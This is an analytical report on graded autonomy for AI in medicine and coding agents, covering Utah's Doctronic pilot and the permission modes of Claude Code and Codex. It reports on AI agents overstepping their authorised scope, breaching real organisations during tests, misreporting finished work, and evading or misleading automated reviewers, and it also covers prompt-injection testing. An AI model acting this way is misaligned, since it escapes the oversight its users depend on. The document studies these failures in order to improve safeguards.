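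Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to comparing degrees of autonomy. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Karin Dembrower and colleagues then counted the cancers that each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion.

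| Who flags scans for discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

On these figures, a hospital could replace one radiologist with AI without doing worse, and even AI alone performs nearly as well as the usual pair. But the radiologists knew that a colleague would also read every scan. A radiologist paired only with AI might become more or less careful over months, and these readings can't show which because they were made under a different arrangement. Radiologists also made every recall decision, so "AI alone" could dismiss a scan but not recall a patient.

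### Guardrailed AMIE: history now, advice later

AMIE is an experimental system from Google that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) presents a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which asks about symptoms but must not give the patient individual medical advice.

One part of the software interviews the patient, and another checks its draft replies for advice before the patient sees them. A third part writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews the file, edits it as needed, and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient first. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, so one physician could supervise many interviews.

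The AI drafts the advice, but its authority is restricted because nothing reaches the patient without a physician's consent. This arrangement is level 5 on the ten-step scale. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, because someone who describes symptoms of a heart attack shouldn't have to wait for a physician to get to the file.

Google's researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. They compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians. Both groups were also barred from giving advice while they took histories, and they wrote up their cases for a supervising physician. Evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews and case notes above those of both groups, and its supervised process also led to better decisions. Supervision took physicians less time than whole consultations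 had in earlier work.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. Physicians don't usually take a history by text and then withhold their opinion, so they had little practice at it. Actors with a script are also easier to interview than patients who forget their medicines or don't mention their drinking.

The trial compared different interviewers with the same level of authority, whereas a test of graded autonomy would give the same interviewer different levels of authority. No group of patients received g-AMIE's advice directly, so the study can't show how many errors the physician's approval prevented. The trial supports having an AI prepare cases for a physician, but it doesn't show whether the physician can safely stop reading them, which is the question in Utah.

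### Utah: approval that is supposed to end

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for its residents. The state used a 2024 law that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a trial. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

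The patient verifies her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software checks the prescription against a national database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the case fits the guidelines, the software authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days of the medicine. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The approved list had about 190 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners.

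News reports described a stricter physician-review rule than the one the state signed. Fortune (2026) described review of the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of later cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) counts patients across all drugs together, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

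| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's software has the same role and drug list in every phase, and only its authority grows, from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-step scale. This is a form of staged permission, but the agreement sets no pass mark for the measures it lists, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The FAA, by contrast, set an exact engine shutdown rate that airlines had to meet for each longer route.

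It matters whether patients are counted by category or overall, because with 190 drugs and 250 patients, many drugs would have only one or two patients in Phase 1, and some would have none. The software might handle blood pressure pills correctly but fail to ask about kidney function before renewing a blood thinner. Even across all drugs, 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% error rate, there would be 240 serious errors for every 20,000 patients.

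### What the first months found

About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

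Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found 97% of all the recommended renewals appropriate.
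- The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

The method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. In the other 3% of cases, both physicians wanted more information before renewing the prescription. Under Phase 2, the patient could already have the drug by the time anyone asked for that information.

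Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and they relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the physician might not have known that anything was missing. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

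Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the system now refers needlessly, but physicians would have reviewed only the more cautious version. The state should probably restart the count of 250 after such a change.

The pilot has no control group either. Phase 1 compares the AI's recommendations with physicians' opinions, but the AI has the same degree of autonomy for every patient. Phase 2 would remove prior approval for everyone at once. If the state instead randomly chose which of the next 1,000 patients' recommendations still needed prior approval, it would learn what the approval contributes.

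### Objections and the newer pilots

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who renew without a reassessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time, since the request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

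The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before Phase 2. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the objection to Phases 2 and 3, when most patients would get their drugs before a physician had reviewed the renewal. However, it is fair to ask how often doctors themselves reassess patients, because Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. A comparison with ordinary renewals would help settle this, but the pilot doesn't include one.

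Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in Phase 1 after seven months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, but HealthDay doesn't mention whether the state had extended it.

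Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah has approved, for prescription refills, pelvic floor exercise plans and acne. The refill and exercise companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which closes part of the gap in Doctronic's agreement. The acne company, Nolla Health, met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

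Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's may write new prescriptions, but only for eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 patients afterwards, then at least 10% a month. Finding no serious errors in 100 patients would rule out only a serious-error rate above about 3%. That test may be tolerable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin, but it would be far too weak for a blood thinner.

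## Permission modes and restricted access for AI agents

Utah's agreement set out in advance when physicians would stop approving every prescription renewal. A programmer using an AI agent decides for herself when to stop approving its every action, often in the middle of a job, by changing the agent's permission mode. The mode determines which actions need approval and whether a person or other software gives it.

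Coding agents are the best-documented case. They read and edit a software project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Most commands are harmless, such as those that run tests, but others can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger.

### Four ways to approve an agent's work

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex | If the user does nothing |
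|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Manual mode | Ask for approval | The agent waits |
| Approve a plan | Plan mode | Read-only mode | The agent reads and proposes, but changes nothing |
| Let an automated check decide | Auto mode | Auto-review | Actions that pass the check go ahead |
| Bypass approval | Bypass permissions | Full access | Nearly everything goes ahead |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval before most edits, commands and uses of the network. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes. When the user approves the plan, the session switches to auto mode or to manual approval of each edit, so the plan itself doesn't limit what the agent does next. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions before they run, except low-risk ones such as editing files in the project folder. Anthropic advises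 using bypass mode only on an isolated machine.

Codex separates scope from authority more clearly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox enforced by the computer's operating system limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these approval requests to a second agent instead of the user, without changing the sandbox's limits.

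Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode, which refuses every action that manual mode would ask about. This mode looks highly autonomous because it never waits for a human, but it permits less than manual mode. It therefore doesn't fit sensibly on a single scale of autonomy.

The two companies now have different defaults. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code normally asked for approval before each file change and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. By late 2026, new versions started in auto mode on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripted runs, which may be unattended, start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule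 or another program approves it.

OpenAI still has the user decide whether an agent may act outside the sandbox. Its September 2026 guide, *权限* ("Permissions"), recommends this for most tasks, and users of the desktop app must turn on the two looser modes before they can select them. Loosening approvals is easier on the command line, where an option added in August lets users hand them to the reviewing agent without changing the settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

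### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI, puts the rate at 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as giving the agent more freedom and stepping in when something looks unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions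 as small.

The increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has approved everything in advance can stop it only by interrupting. So interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before. To measure supervision, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users caught.

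The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous. Anthropic thinks it reflects a gradual build-up of trust, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that manual approval was then the default. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to change the setting. People who disliked the agent's mistakes may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

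The median stretch of unsupervised work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Drivers tend to look away from the road during partial automation, so a programmer is also unlikely to watch an agent's output for 45 minutes.

### One dangerous command among many

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after a long run of harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to act. That rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most requests deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

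Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic then compared each tester's decision with auto mode's decision on the same command.

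| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers were also a poor backup, catching only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

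The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to ordinary programmers. The testers were working on an artificial codebase and had nothing of their own to lose. They may also not have known which folders mattered, whereas a programmer is more likely to notice a command that would delete her own work. On the other hand, she may have approved thousands of requests before, and people who know they are in a study often take more care than usual.

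Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support a product decision and auto mode makes its models more useful for long jobs. The published results don't include how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every unsafe one. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one denial. This suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but it doesn't show how often auto mode is wrong.

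Still, the gap is so large that these problems probably don't reverse it for obviously dangerous commands. The study provides little evidence about subtly dangerous ones, or about a programmer who carefully reviews a few important requests.

A better check could also lead people to give agents more dangerous work, just as a better driving system can make its driver less watchful. In the study, 86% of the dangerous commands got through with human approval and 11% with auto mode, so auto mode would do more harm overall only if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands under it. That seems unlikely for the same person doing the same work, since Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit only about 25% more code changes. Such an increase is more plausible for a company that starts running dozens of agents overnight.

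### Why people reject plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to act. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual requests. A plan appears once, is written in ordinary language, and describes something the user cares about, while requests to run commands come repeatedly and look much alike.

However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design or wants another feature, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. Anthropic could test whether they do by planting dangerous steps in plans, as it did with commands.

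The comparison supports having a person approve the goal and approach while software checks each command. The person would then decide the questions she has an opinion on, and the software would do the repetitive reading.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Anthropic made the direct comparison between people and auto mode, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Some independent evidence of approval fatigue comes from CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), which describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. This figure is self-reported, but it concerns real work, and these respondents were among the more careful users.

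Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison doesn't rely on the artificial codebase, but users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

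Two outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improved version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Apollo withheld from Anthropic throughout, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation.

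Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in a file to make the agent work against its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, where no check was running, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so the test shows that the models resist these attacks but not that auto mode helps.

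The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's system. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with Auto-review. But Auto-review also keeps the sandbox, so the reviewing agent may account for only part of the drop. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI's own figures resemble Anthropic's. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, but that it could also be misled into approving commands. They warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

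All these results apply to particular versions, and it is hard to hold the version constant. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that grades coding agents on whether they follow a policy, used the same version of Claude Code for three models, but that version didn't work with the newly released Claude Opus 5, which had to run on a later one.

### When repeated blocks bring the human back

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Claude Code returns authority to a human when something may be wrong, as an A330 does when its computers revert to alternate law. In Anthropic's own study, however, humans were much worse than auto mode at judging which commands were dangerous.

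The study's figures show how much depends on who prevails when the two disagree. If either the tester or auto mode could block a command, together they would have stopped

937 + 143 − 137 = 943

of the 1,053 commands, or about 90%. If the tester could approve anything that auto mode had blocked, only the 137 commands that both rejected would have been stopped, or 13%.

The real fallback is probably better than that. The testers didn't know that a check had flagged the command, and a warning should make people more careful. A user who has been in auto mode has also seen few requests, so she is more like a tester at the start of a session. But even at the start, testers caught only about 17%.

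It also makes sense to ask the programmer because Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean auto mode lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may block an upload because it doesn't recognise the company's own storage. The programmer knows whose storage it is, and the agent would be stuck without her. The fallback is therefore useful when a block is a false alarm, but she has to judge whether it is one, which makes the fallback risky when the block is correct.

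Returning to manual approval is a reasonably safe reduced mode if the programmer is present, can see what auto mode blocked and why, and has only a few requests to judge. It is also safer because the agent can usually wait for her answer, whereas a pilot who receives control of an aircraft has to fly it at once. This advantage disappears if she returns to 40 requests and approves them all.

Other designs rely less on the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after a reviewing agent denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can still approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewing agent checks it again and can refuse, so a hasty approval is not enough to let the action through.

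Claude Code is stricter about deleting especially important folders than about other actions. In auto mode at a terminal, it asks the user for approval and refuses the deletion if she doesn't respond within two minutes. After three unanswered requests, it stops asking and refuses further deletions. This resembles a car that stops itself when its driver doesn't respond, except that the agent can continue with safe work.

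Nobody is available to answer in some scripted runs. If repeated blocks occur there, Claude Code doesn't carry out the blocked action, but it lets the agent keep working. The agent can then make many further attempts, each of which the check might miss. With an 11% miss rate, and if the misses were independent, at least one of ten dangerous attempts would get through about 69% of the time:

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

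The calculation is a good argument for limiting retries, although misses aren't really independent and an agent that is stuck rather than misbehaving won't make ten dangerous attempts.

A better reduced mode would limit what the agent can do as well as change who approves its actions. After repeated blocks, Claude Code could let the agent read files and write a revised plan, but change nothing else until the user approved the plan. Users seem to examine plans more closely than commands, so this would return the decision to them in a form they review more carefully.

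### Declared and enforced scope

A declared scope is a limit that someone has stated. With an enforced scope, something other than the agent's own judgement stops it from crossing the limit. A programmer who tells her agent not to upload any code has declared a limit, but whether it is enforced depends on her settings.

| How she sets the limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
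| Tells the agent, with approval bypassed | Nothing outside the agent | The agent misreads or disregards the instruction |
| Tells the agent, in auto mode | The automated check | The check misses the action or no longer has the instruction |
| Writes a rule that forbids the upload command | Ordinary software | The rule doesn't recognise the same action in another form |
| Runs the agent in a sandbox with no network access | The operating system | Someone loosens the sandbox |

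The user's limits in the second row can be lost in a long conversation. Auto mode finds them by rereading the conversation, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space and may drop the message that contained a limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

The same mode can also be an enforced restriction in one session and merely an instruction to the agent in another. In Claude Code, plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. But if the user started a terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code only instructs the agent not to edit, and any edit the agent attempts goes through. The screen shows "plan mode on" in both cases. Similarly, a display on Air France 447 didn't specify which protections the crew had lost.

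Users often weaken enforcement themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff, and argue that frequent requests for approval encourage people to write them. A strict mode can therefore make an organisation less safe if people find it annoying enough to switch off.

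Auto mode partly corrects for this by suspending the broadest rules while it is on. An employer can go further and remove the choice. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its staff to keep Codex inside a sandbox and restricts which internet addresses it can reach, with approval needed for unfamiliar ones.

An agent's own report that it followed its instructions is not enough to show that it did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules. In one case, Codex reported that it had written two functions, although its work passed none of the hidden tests. If an agent can be wrong about whether it did the work, it can also be wrong about whether it stayed within its limits.

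The most reliable enforced limits are also the crudest. A sandbox can block every upload, but it can't allow only those that serve the user's purpose. An agent inside the sandbox can also still do harm, such as deleting the project it is working on. An automated check can take purpose into account, but it makes mistakes.

Combining a sandbox with automated review works better than using either alone. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer examined the other 720, rejected seven, and left three for a human. A person can consider three requests carefully, but nobody could do that for all 720.

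Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when a limit is declared but not enforced. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. The testers meant the agents to stay inside the exercise, but its boundary did not contain them.

### Restrictions on whole models

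A permission mode limits one agent on one job. A developer can also restrict a model for everyone by limiting who may use it, limiting which functions users get, or monitoring them more closely. OpenAI did all three in 2026.

OpenAI restored only limited, monitored use of a model built for long tasks. This staged permission suits a model whose faults may appear only after hours of work, provided that someone can stop the model quickly.

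In September 2026, OpenAI classified its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Other customers could use the model for ordinary work, but their version refuses advanced cyber requests. Both groups use a model with the same capabilities but have different permissions. The restriction depends on the refusals working and on the testers not sharing their access.

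OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned October release. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Refusing certain topics would not have solved this, because the fault could affect any task. A user who asked the model to tidy one folder could not rely on it to leave the others alone.

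In principle, OpenAI could instead have released GPT-6.1 Astra with an enforced scope. Codex already has a cloud version that runs in isolated containers on OpenAI's machines, with no internet access by default while the agent is working. Restricting the model to those containers would have limited the damage it could do and let some customers use it. But customers would have had little reason to trust the work it did there, and many would have wanted to connect it to their own systems. Once a model runs on customers' computers, the developer depends on their settings, and judging by Claude Code's figures, many customers would probably have bypassed the limits.

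Shelving the model was probably the right decision for a general release, but it left open whether a smaller, enforced scope would have been acceptable and what evidence would justify widening that scope. By late November, the documentation menu in OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* listed GPT-6.2 as the latest model. A new version number doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the fault. To check, outsiders would need results from the same scope tests on both versions, preferably with permission modes set the way customers set them.
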